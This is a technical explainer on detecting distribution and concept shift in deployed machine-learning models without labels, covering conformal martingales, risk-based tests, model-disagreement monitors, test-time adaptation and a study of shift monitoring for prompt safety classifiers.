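When labels are missing, testing a fixed model's predictions instead is still a test of the inputs, because each prediction is a function of the input, h(x). If the distribution of x stays the same, so does the distribution of h(x). This applies to the detectors described in *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) that monitor predicted labels or their probabilities to find concept shifts. It also applies to tests of entropy and confidence, and to methods that estimate a model's error without labels.

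When two models are fixed, the input alone determines whether they disagree, so tracking their disagreement is also a test of the inputs. *STUDD* (2021) trains a student model to copy the deployed model's predictions and reports a concept shift if the student starts making more copying errors. Solozobov lists disagreement as a way to detect concept shift, though the loan experiment didn't include it. In the example with the flipped label, the two models disagree on inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, which make up 10% of the stream both before and after the flip.

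Disagreement between two models can reveal a concept shift if one of them has learned from labels that arrived after the shift. A model trained on labels collected after the flip would disagree with the old model on almost every input. The evidence comes from the new labels, so retraining a model on its own predictions for new inputs would add none.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, monitor the share of inputs that fall in a classifier's margin, the region where its predictions are uncertain. They say that this can "vicariously track" changes in P(Y given X). On six datasets with artificially induced drift and four from cybersecurity, the method performed about as well as a detector that had all the labels. Its success is consistent with the proof. Apart from false alarms, the share of inputs in the margin can change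 only if the inputs change, so the inputs in those datasets must have changed too.

### When label shift and class-conditional shift are visible

The distribution of the inputs is a sum over the classes:

P(x) = Σ P(y) · P(x given y).

A label shift changes the first factor in each term and a class-conditional shift changes the second. Either shift normally changes the sum, but the changes can cancel out.

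Suppose there are two classes, A and B, whose inputs are normally distributed with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A model predicts A for negative inputs and B for positive ones, which is correct for 84% of each class. The table shows three shifts. Its last column gives the typical number of shifted inputs a bettor would need to turn a capital of 1 into 100 if the bettor knew both input distributions and started betting at the shift. This number is ln 100 divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

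| Shift | Mean of X | Accuracy | Inputs until the capital reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classes swap places, each with a frequency of 50% | 0 → 0 | 84% → 16% | Never |
| The classes swap places, with frequencies of 52% for A and 48% for B | −0.04 → 0.04 | 84% → 16% | About 2,600 |
| The frequencies change from 50/50 to 80% for A and 20% for B | 0 → −0.6 | 84% → 84% | About 44 |

How easily a shift can be detected from the inputs is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The first swap is a large class-conditional shift, but no test of the inputs can detect it because P(X) is an equal mixture of the same two bell curves before and after. If the class frequencies are slightly unequal, the swap is detectable in principle, but the model would make thousands of wrong predictions before even an ideal bettor was likely to raise an alarm. The change in frequencies is easy to detect but has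 no effect on this model's accuracy.

With two classes, a pure label shift is always visible in principle, unless the classes have identical input distributions. If the frequency of B changes from π to π′, then P(x) changes by

(π′ − π) · (P(x given B) − P(x given A)),

which can't be zero everywhere unless the classes look the same.

With three classes, a label shift can leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged. In Vovk's example of a model that tells colds, flu and Covid-19 apart, suppose that half of Covid-19 patients have symptoms exactly like a cold and the other half exactly like flu. If the frequencies change from 30% colds, 30% flu and 40% Covid-19 to 40%, 40% and 20%, half of all patients still have cold symptoms and half still have flu symptoms. No test of the symptoms can detect that Covid-19 has become half as common.

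An exact swap of two classes is unlikely to occur naturally, but a change in the definition of the label automatically produces exact cancellation. If a bank starts counting a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90, some borrowers move from the good class to the bad one. This changes the class frequencies, and probably the distribution of X in each class, but the overall distribution of X stays the same because the applicants are the same.

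### The four cases of delayed labelling

Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, analysed which changes can be detected before the labels arrive. Gomes and colleagues present the analysis as a table of four cases, in which "important" means the change affects the decision rule.

| | P(Y given X) changes | P(Y given X) stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **P(X) changes** | Important and observable | Observable |
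| **P(X) stays the same** | Important and unobservable | No drift |

In the top left cell, both distributions change, but the inputs reveal only the change in P(X). A monitor without labels can therefore tell the two rows apart but not the two columns. Solozobov's experiment had a scenario for each cell of the top row. Both scenarios changed the features in the same way, and one also changed the outcomes. Any monitor that uses only the features and a fixed model must give the same readings in both.

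Later work makes the same division but usually calls a change in P(Y given X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift". Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) say in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that without labels one can detect only virtual drift and mixtures of the two. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) says that only virtual drift "has to be considered" in unsupervised settings. This makes sense for a sensor network with nothing to predict, but real drift can still ruin a deployed model's predictions when no labels are available.

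A universal drift detector is one that works for every kind of stream given enough data. If it uses only the inputs, it finds every change in P(X) and no others. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues report in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that a universal unsupervised detector exists. Their result is consistent with this limit because they also count tests of the joint distribution of X and Y as unsupervised, and those tests need labels.

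They also prove that no universal detector exists for changes in P(Y given X), even with labels. One difficulty is that an input measured precisely enough hardly ever occurs twice, so a test can't compare the labels of the same input before and after a suspected shift. It has to rely on an assumption about how the labels of similar inputs are related.

### When a concept shift leaves a trace in the inputs

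Some concept shifts also change the inputs. This can happen when the label causes the input, as in the earlier flu example. In credit scoring, by contrast, the applicant's circumstances influence repayment, so P(Y given X) can change without affecting who applies.

Whether a change can be detected also depends on which inputs the monitor receives. Suppose the new microbial strain raises the rate of sepsis among children from 5% to 25%, and that children are 20% of patients (all figures in this example are invented). A monitor that records only age cannot detect this change. Suppose the monitor also records whether the pulse is rapid, as it is in 80% of children with sepsis and 20% of other children. The share of children with a rapid pulse then rises from 23% to 35%, and a bettor who knew these figures would typically need about 625 patients to reach a capital of 100. *Learning Concept Drift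 Using Adaptive Training Set Formation Strategy* (Kohail, 2011) reports that Zliobaite's analysis showed that some types of drift can be detected only with labels or additional external features. A rapid pulse works as such a feature because sepsis causes it.

In some streams, earlier outcomes become part of later inputs. A borrower who defaults may apply for another loan with the default on record. A concept shift among the first loans can then show up in later applications, even if the monitor never receives a label. But this evidence appears only after the outcome, so detecting the shift this way may be no faster than waiting for the label.

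Finally, one event can change both distributions. In a recession, people with lower incomes may apply for loans while defaults become more common at every income level. But an event can affect an application's contents only if it happens before the application. If a factory closes six months after its workers took out loans, more of them may default, but their applications cannot contain any trace of the closure. A longer label delay leaves more time for such events between the input and the outcome.

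### Consequences and assumptions

According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), many detectors that work without labels monitor P(X) on the assumption that it often changes at the same time as P(Y given X), and they miss concept shifts that leave P(X) unchanged. The assumption may be reasonable for a particular stream, but probability theory does not require it.

If we know what kind of shift has occurred, we can calculate the change in P(Y given X) from the inputs without any new labels. In the example with two normal classes, suppose we know that only the class frequencies can change. A mean of −0.6 then implies that class A makes up 80% of the stream. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input at x = 0 belongs to A has risen from 50% to 80%.

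However, we cannot confirm from the inputs that only the frequencies changed. A pure covariate shift, which leaves P(Y given X) unchanged, could have produced exactly the same 80/20 mixture. An input at x = 0 would then still belong to A with a probability of 50%. Both shifts give the inputs the same distribution, so by the proof above no test of the inputs can distinguish them. The conclusion about P(Y given X) therefore depends on the assumed type of shift, and that assumption has to come from labels or from knowledge of the field.

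Past labels can at least show how P(X) and P(Y given X) have changed together before. *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams* (Krempl and Spiliopoulou, 2013) describes drift mining, which looks for stable relationships between these changes in historical labelled data. If it finds one, it can then update the model from new inputs before their labels arrive. This replaces a general assumption with one measured from past data, but the relationship still has to hold for the next shift. A bank that learned this relationship from past recessions could not rely on it after the definition of default changed.

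### How to interpret a silent monitor

A monitor that has raised no alarm may have missed a change in the inputs, for example because the shift is weak or recent, or because the score doesn't respond to it. Even if P(X) is exactly the same as before, the model's accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, as the flipped-label example shows.

How reassuring the silence is depends on which shifts tend to occur. Suppose that a model's accuracy drops seriously in 10% of quarters, and that the monitor raises an alarm in 75% of those quarters and in 5% of the others. After a quarter without an alarm, the probability of a drop is

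(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.8%.

If all the drops came from pure concept shifts, the monitor would raise an alarm in 5% of quarters with a drop and 5% of quarters without one. The probability of a drop in a quarter without an alarm would then be 10%, the same as across all quarters.

The 75% detection rate has to be estimated from earlier quarters with known labels, and usually few of those had a serious drop. If the monitor raised an alarm in 9 out of 12 such quarters, a 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 43% to 95%. The probability that a quarter without an alarm had a serious drop could then be anywhere from about 0.6% to 6%. Even this range assumes that future drops will have the same mix of causes as past ones.

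A monitor's silence is especially risky if the team collects labels only after an alarm. Krempl and Spiliopoulou list methods that request labels only after a detector has found a change in P(X). After a pure concept shift, such a system requests new labels only if it happens to raise a false alarm. Requesting labels only for the inputs the model is least sure about can also fail, because the relation between X and Y may change where the model is confident, and the system then never collects the labels that would reveal the error. Krempl and Spiliopoulou recommend sampling from the whole range of inputs. To detect pure concept shifts, a team also has to keep collecting some of these labels while the monitor is silent.

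## Does an alarm mean that the model has become less accurate?

An alarm is evidence that the inputs are not exchangeable, but the model may still predict as well as before, or better. Podkopaev and Ramdas call such a shift benign.

How much an alarm says about accuracy depends on how common benign shifts are. Take the earlier monitor, which raises an alarm in 75% of the quarters with a serious drop in accuracy and in 5% of the others. If 10% of quarters have such a drop, its probability after an alarm is

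(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 62.5%.

If benign shifts raise the chance of an alarm without a loss of accuracy from 5% to 30%, the probability that an alarm means the model has become less accurate falls to 22%. A more sensitive test can lower this probability further, because it also detects more of the benign shifts.

### Easy inputs and robust models

Some shifts make a model more accurate because they bring easier inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around −1 and 1. The second class makes up 25% of the original data, and the model is the best possible one for that mixture. Because the second class is rarer, the model misclassifies 33% of it but only 6% of the first, for an overall error rate of 12.7%. If the second class shrinks to 10% of the stream, the error rate falls to 8.7%, and if it grows to 75%, the error rate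 rises to 26%. Both changes alter the distribution of inputs, so either can set off an input-only martingale.

In other cases the inputs become no easier, but the model stays accurate on them. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then distorted the digits in several ways. Only shifting the digit sideways or up and down consistently raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points, although this arguably looks like the mildest distortion to a person. An input's strange appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will get it wrong.

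Even if P(Y given X) has stayed the same, the model may have become less accurate. In another simulation, one class lies near the centre of a circle and the other on a 120-degree arc of it. A straight line separates the two almost perfectly. When the second class later spreads around the whole circle, the labelling rule is unchanged, but the straight line no longer separates the classes. A covariate shift is harmless only if the model has learned a rule that also works on the new inputs.

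In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly dropped when they tested it on each later half-year. But several tests that measure the distance between old and new inputs flagged the later periods heavily, according to the paper's project page, which identifies the data as GEMINI. The alarms were correct that the inputs had changed, but the shift was benign, so retraining the model after each alarm would have gained a hospital little.

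### Streams that were never exchangeable

Dependence between inputs can cause an alarm when neither the distribution nor the model has changed. In an extreme case, suppose all 16 predictions for a sepsis patient have the same p-value p. A linear bet with ε = −1 then multiplies the capital by (1.5 − p)¹⁶ over the patient's stay, which is more than 100 whenever p is below 0.17. Even if the distribution had not changed, about one in six patients would have a p-value this low, and any one of them could raise the capital from 1 to the alarm threshold.

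Thinning, which means testing only some of the inputs, reduces this problem. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically, scores 20 places apart have a correlation of only 0.12. Testing every 20th input therefore makes the bets nearly fair, though the 1% bound is still only approximate. It also loses only about a quarter of the information about the average score. With this correlation, 1,000 successive scores estimate the average about as precisely as 53 independent scores would, and the 50 scores left after thinning estimate it about as precisely as 39 would.

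Keeping one input per patient restores the exact guarantee if the patients are exchangeable. In Kopanitsa's study, this would leave about 36 to 48 inputs a day instead of 560 to 750. Detecting a shift that requires 50 inputs would then take more than a day instead of about two hours, assuming the remaining inputs are equally informative.

A test can also treat a block of inputs, such as a whole day, as one observation and score its average strangeness. Patients within a day may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the days are exchangeable. However, the bettor can bet only once a day. Linear bets with ε between −1 and 1 multiply the capital by at most 1.5 each day, so they need at least 12 days to turn 1 into 100. A power bet with ε = 0.5 and a year of reference days could do it in two or three days if the shift made each day stranger than nearly all earlier ones.

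Days are not exchangeable if weekends differ from weekdays. Using whole weeks as blocks solves this but makes the test even slower. A faster solution is to rank each input only against earlier inputs from the same hour of the week. If all orders within each of these groups are equally likely, whatever happens in the other groups, the p-values are still independent and uniform. However, a week has 168 hours, so the reference sets become very small.

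Shuffling each day's batch, as Vovk and colleagues suggest, removes patterns within a day but does not separate similar inputs that arrive on the same day. If a bus accident brings 40 injured passengers to the emergency department, all 40 stay in that day's batch, and their p-values may all be small. A random order within each day is therefore not enough for exact validity.

Seasonal changes are harder to handle because winter patients differ from summer patients no matter how one thins or shuffles the stream. A monitor that started in June has no earlier winter for comparison. Its alarm in December may correctly signal a change in the inputs, but someone who knows the hospital has to judge whether that change is normal for the season.

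### Testing for a rise in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and test directly for the harm its users care about. The user chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The average loss is called the risk, and the null hypothesis is that the risk has risen by no more than a tolerance:

new risk ≤ old risk + tolerance.

One version of the test bets on the losses Zᵢ. For each candidate value m of the new risk, the bettor's capital is

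K(m) = ∏ (1 + λᵢ(Zᵢ − m)),

where each stake λᵢ depends only on earlier losses. If the true risk is m, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the capital reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The test rules out every m whose capital has reached 1/δ, and the smallest remaining m is a lower bound L for the new risk. A labelled sample from before deployment gives an upper bound U for the old risk. The test raises an alarm when

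L > U + tolerance.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. This guarantee holds only if the loss is bounded and the observations are independent, so repeated readings from one patient are a problem here too.

However, the observations need not all have the same distribution. For a stream that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the betting bound with a different bound and test the average risk since monitoring began. Unless the bounds fail, which has a small probability, a seasonal change then causes an alarm only if it raises this average by more than the tolerance. But averaging over the whole stream makes late changes slower to detect. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 predictions and then jumps to 30%, the average takes about 3,333 more predictions to pass 15%.

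#### The comparison with conformal martingales

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared their approach on the two-class example with conformal martingales that also used labels. The martingales' score was the total probability that the model gave to labels it considered more likely than the true one. They ran each scenario 50 times. The error rates in the table follow from the simulation's setup.

| Scenario | Share of the second class | Model's error rate | Response of the martingales |
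|---|---|---|---|
| Shift before the first observation | 75% throughout | 26% | No growth |
| Shift after 100 observations | 25% → 75% | 13% → 26% | Only a small fraction raised an alarm |
| Slow, benign drift | 10% → 45% | 9% → 18% | Weak |
| Slow, harmful drift | 50% → 85% | 19% → 29% | Weak, much as in the benign case |
| Fast, harmful drift | 10% → 90% | 9% → 30% | Consistent alarms |

The first two rows are weak evidence of how well a well-designed martingale would perform. If the shift comes before the first observation, the stream is exchangeable, so a martingale needs stored data from before deployment to detect anything. A hundred observations are also a very small reference set. The comparison used only the Ville procedure, not CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts, which work better for later shifts.

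The slow drifts reveal a more basic problem. The error rate rises by the same 9 percentage points in both. The first drift is benign only because the stream starts with a lower error rate than the original data, which had 13%. A martingale that compares the stream with its own past has no such benchmark. Even with a fixed reference set, it would measure how far the scores had moved, which does not translate into an acceptable or unacceptable loss of accuracy. (Some weighted martingales can tolerate a benign covariate shift.)

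#### The case for testing the inputs anyway

However, a risk test needs labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test allows for labels that arrive late or only for some inputs, but it cannot detect a shift until the first shifted inputs have labels. For the sepsis model, those labels take 3 to 14 days to arrive, and an input-only martingale receives thousands of shifted inputs in that time. For card fraud, the labels take one to six months.

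Testing the inputs gives an earlier warning only when a change affects them, and the warning does not show whether anything is wrong with the model. It is most useful where a team can obtain some labels faster than usual. After an alarm, a hospital could ask doctors to review a random sample of 200 recent cases. If the model's error rate were about 13%, this sample would estimate it to within about 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the alarm proved unnecessary, the doctors would have reviewed 200 cases, but the hospital would have avoided retraining the model.

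### Predicting the model's errors

Even if no labels ever arrive, a monitor can check whether the new inputs resemble those on which the model failed in the past. This check cannot reveal a pure concept shift, but it can distinguish some harmful covariate shifts from benign ones.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on labelled data to predict the size of the first model's error from the input. Replacing the true errors in the risk test with these predictions works badly when the second model is inaccurate, so they use it only to flag inputs that are likely to have large errors. They use labelled data to choose two cut-offs, one for what counts as a large error and one for when to flag an input. They look for the pair that finds the largest share of the large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

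After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged inputs. Some flags are false, so it subtracts the share of false flags in the old data:

share of large errors ≥ share flagged now − share falsely flagged in the old data.

This holds if false flags have not become more common. The test then puts confidence bounds around both the estimated share of large errors and its old value, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do, and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds the old value by more than a tolerance.

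The assumption can fail in an ordinary harmful shift. Suppose the second model flags 10% of the old inputs, 8% correctly and 2% falsely. If the flagged kind of input becomes twice as common, total flags rise to 20% and false flags to 4%. Subtracting the old 2% gives an estimate of 18% correctly flagged inputs, but the true figure is 16%. In the experiments of Amoukou and colleagues, the assumption failed in about half the cases, but the share of false flags usually rose by less than 1 percentage point, which a small tolerance would often cover. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so the test may still miss a harmful shift.

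In the main experiments, parts of four tabular datasets were removed before training and gradually put back after deployment. The second models, which predicted the errors, explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in them. Even so, the flagging method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the test used the predicted errors directly, it detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same test with true labels raised an alarm, so these figures measure how closely the method's alarms match those of a test with labels.

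The results on natural shifts were less encouraging. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate model for each US state and Puerto Rico on 2014 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They applied each model to the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. Only 1.9% of alarms were false, but the method missed 52% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence about a model's accuracy than an alarm is.

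### Measuring disagreement between models

Another approach is to check how much the training data constrain predictions for new inputs by comparing several models that fit the old data equally well. If they disagree about the new inputs, at least one of them must be wrong, and the deployed model may be among those that are.

Nguyen and colleagues use this idea in D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. The last layer of their neural network produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of one fixed score. The average over this distribution gives the model's actual predictions, while random draws from it provide alternative ones. D3M works in three steps:

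1. Draw many random batches of old inputs that played no part in training. For each batch, generate several sets of alternative predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's own predictions.
2. Do the same for a batch of new inputs.
3. Raise an alarm if the new rate is among the highest 10% of the old ones (or another chosen percentage).

D3M needs neither labels nor the training data after deployment. But it tests each batch separately and does not accumulate evidence across batches. At the 10% level, testing one batch a day would produce about three false alarms a month even without any shift.

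The table shows how often the alarm went off for batches of 50 inputs on which the model was less accurate. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that trains new models after deployment. The input test trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Data | D3M | Detectron | Input test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, patients from other hospitals | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of photographs | 74% | 83% | 4% |
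| Camelyon17, tissue images from another hospital | 99% | 96% | 59% |

On the photographs, the input test did no better than chance with 50 inputs, but both disagreement methods usually detected the problem. D3M's results on the heart data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

In the hospital data with the benign drift, D3M raised few alarms. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included patients over 85. As the share of older patients grew, the model's performance fell and D3M detected the change more often. These two experiments are the best evidence that D3M can separate benign from harmful shifts. The input tests also detected the shift in the second experiment, so only the first distinguishes D3M from them.

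#### When does disagreement imply harm?

The theory assumes that the correct label for each input has not changed. If the true labelling rule is also among the candidate models, then a deployed model that makes more errors on the new inputs will disagree more often with at least one candidate, the true rule.

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues does not establish that an alarm means the model has become less accurate. It requires the disagreement rate between the two models to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's error rate on old data and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. This distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement between the two models is such an event, so its rate can rise by at most κ. The condition can therefore never hold for a real shift.

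The guarantee against false alarms is also limited. It covers only shifts under which no well-fitting candidate disagrees with the deployed model more than before, which excludes some harmless shifts. In an example from Amoukou and colleagues, the deployed model classifies every new input correctly. The new inputs lie to the right of the old ones, where the training data are also consistent with a different boundary. A second model fits the old data equally well but misclassifies the new inputs, and its disagreement with the deployed model causes a false alarm.

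On streams whose first 1,300 inputs contained no shift, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests with 100 inputs and in 1,493 of 1,700 tests with 1,000 inputs. So many alarms without any shift suggest that the calibration in this comparison was faulty, so the comparison is weak evidence about disagreement methods in general.

Harmful shifts can also go undetected. If the candidates disagree with the deployed model at least as much on the old inputs as on the new ones, the idealized version of D3M detects a harmful shift only about as often as it raises false alarms, however many inputs it receives. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer other models fit the old data equally well.

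### Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

Some models keep changing after deployment through test-time adaptation, which updates their parameters on each batch of unlabelled inputs, for example to make their predictions more confident. This often improves accuracy on blurred or noisy images, but it can also reduce accuracy. In the most extreme failure, the model assigns every image to the same class. A monitor for an adapting model therefore has to detect harm from the adaptation as well as from the shift.

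In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend the method of Amoukou and colleagues to models that are updated after deployment. They flag an input if the model's confidence in its most likely label is low, so they don't need a second model. They choose a new confidence threshold after each update, using 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment, because a fixed threshold would soon become useless with methods that make the model more confident over time.

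Their assumption is weaker because it takes missed errors into account. For any model,

error rate = share flagged − share falsely flagged + share of missed errors.

Subtracting the old share of false flags therefore gives a valid lower bound as long as that share has not risen by more than the current share of missed errors. In the earlier example, false flags rose from 2% to 4%, so the assumption still holds if the model now makes errors that go unflagged on at least 2% of inputs. For a simple error rate, this assumption is equivalent to the bound it supports, so verifying it requires labels.

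Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a false-alarm probability of at most 20%. On images with severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It correctly raised no alarm on unchanged images, or on satellite images where the error rate rose gradually but remained within the tolerance. The assumption held in most of the experiments after the first few steps. It failed throughout on severely noisy images when the model did not adapt, because the threshold then stayed fixed too.

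The monitor also detected a model that had collapsed into predicting a single class. It could have missed the collapse, since it relied on that model's own confidence. It probably worked because the collapsed model was also wrong on nearly all the old labelled examples, so the new threshold flagged almost everything.

Low confidence was a poor signal for methods that adapt only the last layer. For those methods, Schirmer and colleagues got tighter bounds by using the distance between an input and the nearest class centre. A team therefore has to choose a signal that suits its adaptation method, and it needs labelled data from a shifted distribution to check the choice.

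#### Entropy matching

Betting can also guide the adaptation. *Protected test-time adaptation via online entropy matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduced POEM, which bets on changes in the entropy of the model's predictions, then updates the model so that the entropies return to their old distribution. Most other methods lower the entropy, which can make a model overconfident even when nothing has changed.

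A linear bet shows how this works. Suppose high entropies get p-values near 1. If the bet 1 + ε(p − 0.5) matches the density of the new p-values, the share of new inputs with a p-value below p is

p − εp(1 − p)/2.

With ε = 1, an image at the 90th percentile of the old entropies is only at the 85.5th percentile of the new ones. The update therefore moves its entropy towards the 85.5th percentile of the old distribution. Without a shift, ε stays close to zero, so the target entropy is almost the same as the current one and the model hardly changes.

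Schirmer and colleagues point out that a change in entropy need not mean worse performance. Nor does restoring the old entropies guarantee that the predictions are right. A martingale on the adapted model's entropy could stop raising alarms because adaptation had removed the change in entropy, even though the errors remained.

### What the alarms of safety classifiers measured

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* shows that a high detection rate can be weak evidence about accuracy. The study tested four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, on five kinds of shift. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, and the monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with those at the start of the stream. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and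 set the alarm threshold from 50 simulated streams that had no shift.

The monitor detected the shift in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. A detection counted only if a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, though the delay depended on the classifier and the shift. The monitor took 94 prompts on average to detect a switch to Singlish when it used Llama Guard, a large language model that Meta trained for this task, and 32 when it used a much smaller classifier.

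The author cautions that these figures measure a constructed change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, whereas the earlier ones were harmless. If a classifier gives harmful prompts higher scores, it is working correctly, but the higher scores cause the monitor to raise an alarm. In one of the five shifts, the software cut long prompts to their first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 prompts contained only harmless introductory text. The monitor still detected this shift after an average of 25 to 47 prompts.

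On the matching streams without a shift, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier. The rate also depended on the mix of traffic. In a separate experiment with one classifier and more varied prompts, it was 5.4 times as high as before unless the author recalibrated the threshold on similar traffic. A threshold set on a narrow sample of ordinary prompts can therefore cause many false alarms when users' prompts vary normally.

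The study also tested a way to adapt automatically after an alarm. The method used conformal prediction to give each prompt a set of possible labels that should contain the true one 90% of the time. To correct for the shift, it gave old examples more weight if they resembled the new prompts. The weights came from a logistic regression trained to distinguish old embeddings from new ones.

For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the old examples from the new prompts perfectly, so every old example received the same minimum weight and the weighting had no useful effect. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of label sets containing the true label on a set of real jailbreak prompts, which users wrote to get around safety rules. The share rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and by 20.5 for ShieldGemma, Google's classifier. The author did not repeat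 the measurement for the other shifts. All the old examples were harmless and all the new prompts had the label "harmful", so no weighting of the old examples can show how often a classifier misjudges harmful prompts.

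## How can late labels be added without losing the false-alarm guarantee?

Even labels that arrive weeks late can reveal a pure concept shift or a loss of accuracy, which a test of the inputs alone cannot. One test can run on the inputs as they arrive and another on the labelled pairs as the labels come in. Combining their evidence is hard because both tests use the same patients or transactions, and some natural ways of combining their capitals cause false alarms.

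### Splitting the false-alarm budget

The simplest valid design runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs and updates its capital S whenever an input arrives. The other updates its capital S′ whenever a label arrives, by ranking the new labelled pair's score among those of the earlier labelled pairs. This score can use the label, so it could be the size of the model's error. The team raises an alarm when either capital reaches 2/α, which is 200 for α = 1%.

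If the pairs are exchangeable, Ville's inequality limits each capital's chance of ever reaching 200 to 0.5%. The chance that at least one of them does is at most the sum:

P(S ever reaches 2/α, or S′ does) ≤ α/2 + α/2 = α.

This bound, called the union bound, holds however strongly the two tests depend on each other and however far one lags behind the other.

As with several scores for the inputs, the higher threshold costs little. If the capital grows by a factor of 1.4 per shifted input, reaching 200 instead of 100 takes about two more inputs, which arrive within four or five minutes in Kopanitsa's study. The split need not be equal, either. A team that worries mostly about concept shift could set the thresholds at 125 for the labelled test and 500 for the inputs, since 0.8% + 0.2% is still 1%. (Running two tests can also help to identify the cause of a shift, which is why Prinster and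 colleagues do it.)

Each bettor may use only the earlier p-values of its own test. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both scores rank the patients identically, so each labelled p-value repeats an input p-value from two weeks before. A bettor on the labelled test who looked at the input p-values would then know every result in advance. It could bet on large values when p is above one half and on small values otherwise, multiplying its capital by 1 + |p − 0.5| each time. The capital would typically pass 200 after about 25 labels, although nothing had changed. Real scores are less alike, but any correlation gives such a bettor an unfair advantage.

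### Why multiplying the capitals usually fails

If the two tests were independent, multiplying their capitals would be better than splitting the budget. Two capitals of 20 would multiply to 400, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 100, whereas neither is close to the 200 that each test would need if the budget were split evenly.

But the tests are not independent. Take again two scores that rank the observations identically, and let both tests use the linear bet with ε = 1. Each capital changes by the factor 1 + (p − 0.5), so the product changes by the square of that factor. Without a shift, p − 0.5 has mean 0 and variance 1/12, so the average factor is

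E[(1 + (p − 0.5))²] = 1 + 1/12.

After 100 observations, the expected product is (13/12)¹⁰⁰, or about 3,000. A fair bettor's would be 1.

Most of that average comes from rare streams with enormous capital, so it exaggerates how often the monitor would raise a false alarm. The product here is S², which reaches 100 when S reaches 10, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that is at most 10%. In general, a product can only reach c if one of the capitals has reached √c, which has a probability of at most 2/√c. A team could therefore safely multiply any two capitals if it used a threshold of 40,000, but it would gain nothing, because by the time the product reached 40,000, one of the capitals would already have reached 200 and set off the split alarm.

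The effect of weaker dependence also compounds. If the two p-values have a correlation of 0.3, the average factor is about 1 + 0.3/12, so the expected product after 1,000 labelled patients is around 50 billion. A negative correlation would push the average below 1, but only while both tests bet in the same direction.

### Two p-values that are independent

Vovk found a way to get two independent p-values from each observation, so their martingales can be multiplied. His method is for classification, where the label takes finitely many values.

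The label p-value depends on the observation only through its label. Every label gets a score, for example its rarity, and the new label's score is ranked among those of all labels so far. The label-conditional p-value ranks the new observation only among observations with the same label:

p = ( #{i : yᵢ = yₙ, vᵢ > vₙ} + u · #{i : yᵢ = yₙ, vᵢ = vₙ} ) / #{i : yᵢ = yₙ}.

By Vovk's theorem, if the observations are exchangeable, the label p-values and label-conditional p-values are all jointly independent and uniform. This also requires that the scores not depend on the order of the observations and that the two kinds of p-value use separate random numbers to break ties.

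The proof works backwards through the stream, like the argument with the bag of tiles. Suppose the bag holds six pictures of a 0 and four of a 1, and we draw the last observation in two steps. We first learn only its label, say 1, which determines the label p-value. The picture is still equally likely to be any of the four 1s, so its rank among them is uniform, whatever the label p-value was. We then look at the picture, remove the tile and repeat the argument with the remaining nine.

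Independence makes the product fair. If the bets on the two p-values have payoffs f and g, the average of the combined payoff is the product of the averages:

E[f(p) · g(p′)] = E[f(p)] · E[g(p′)] = 1.

The product of the capitals is therefore a test martingale, and the threshold of 1/α applies to it directly.

#### The result on handwritten digits

Vovk tried this on the USPS dataset, which contains 9,298 scanned digits in a fixed order. Earlier work had shown that the digits are not exchangeable, and the best martingale until then had turned a capital of 1 into more than 10¹⁸. That martingale used the ratio between an image's distance to the nearest image of another digit and its distance to the nearest image of the same digit.

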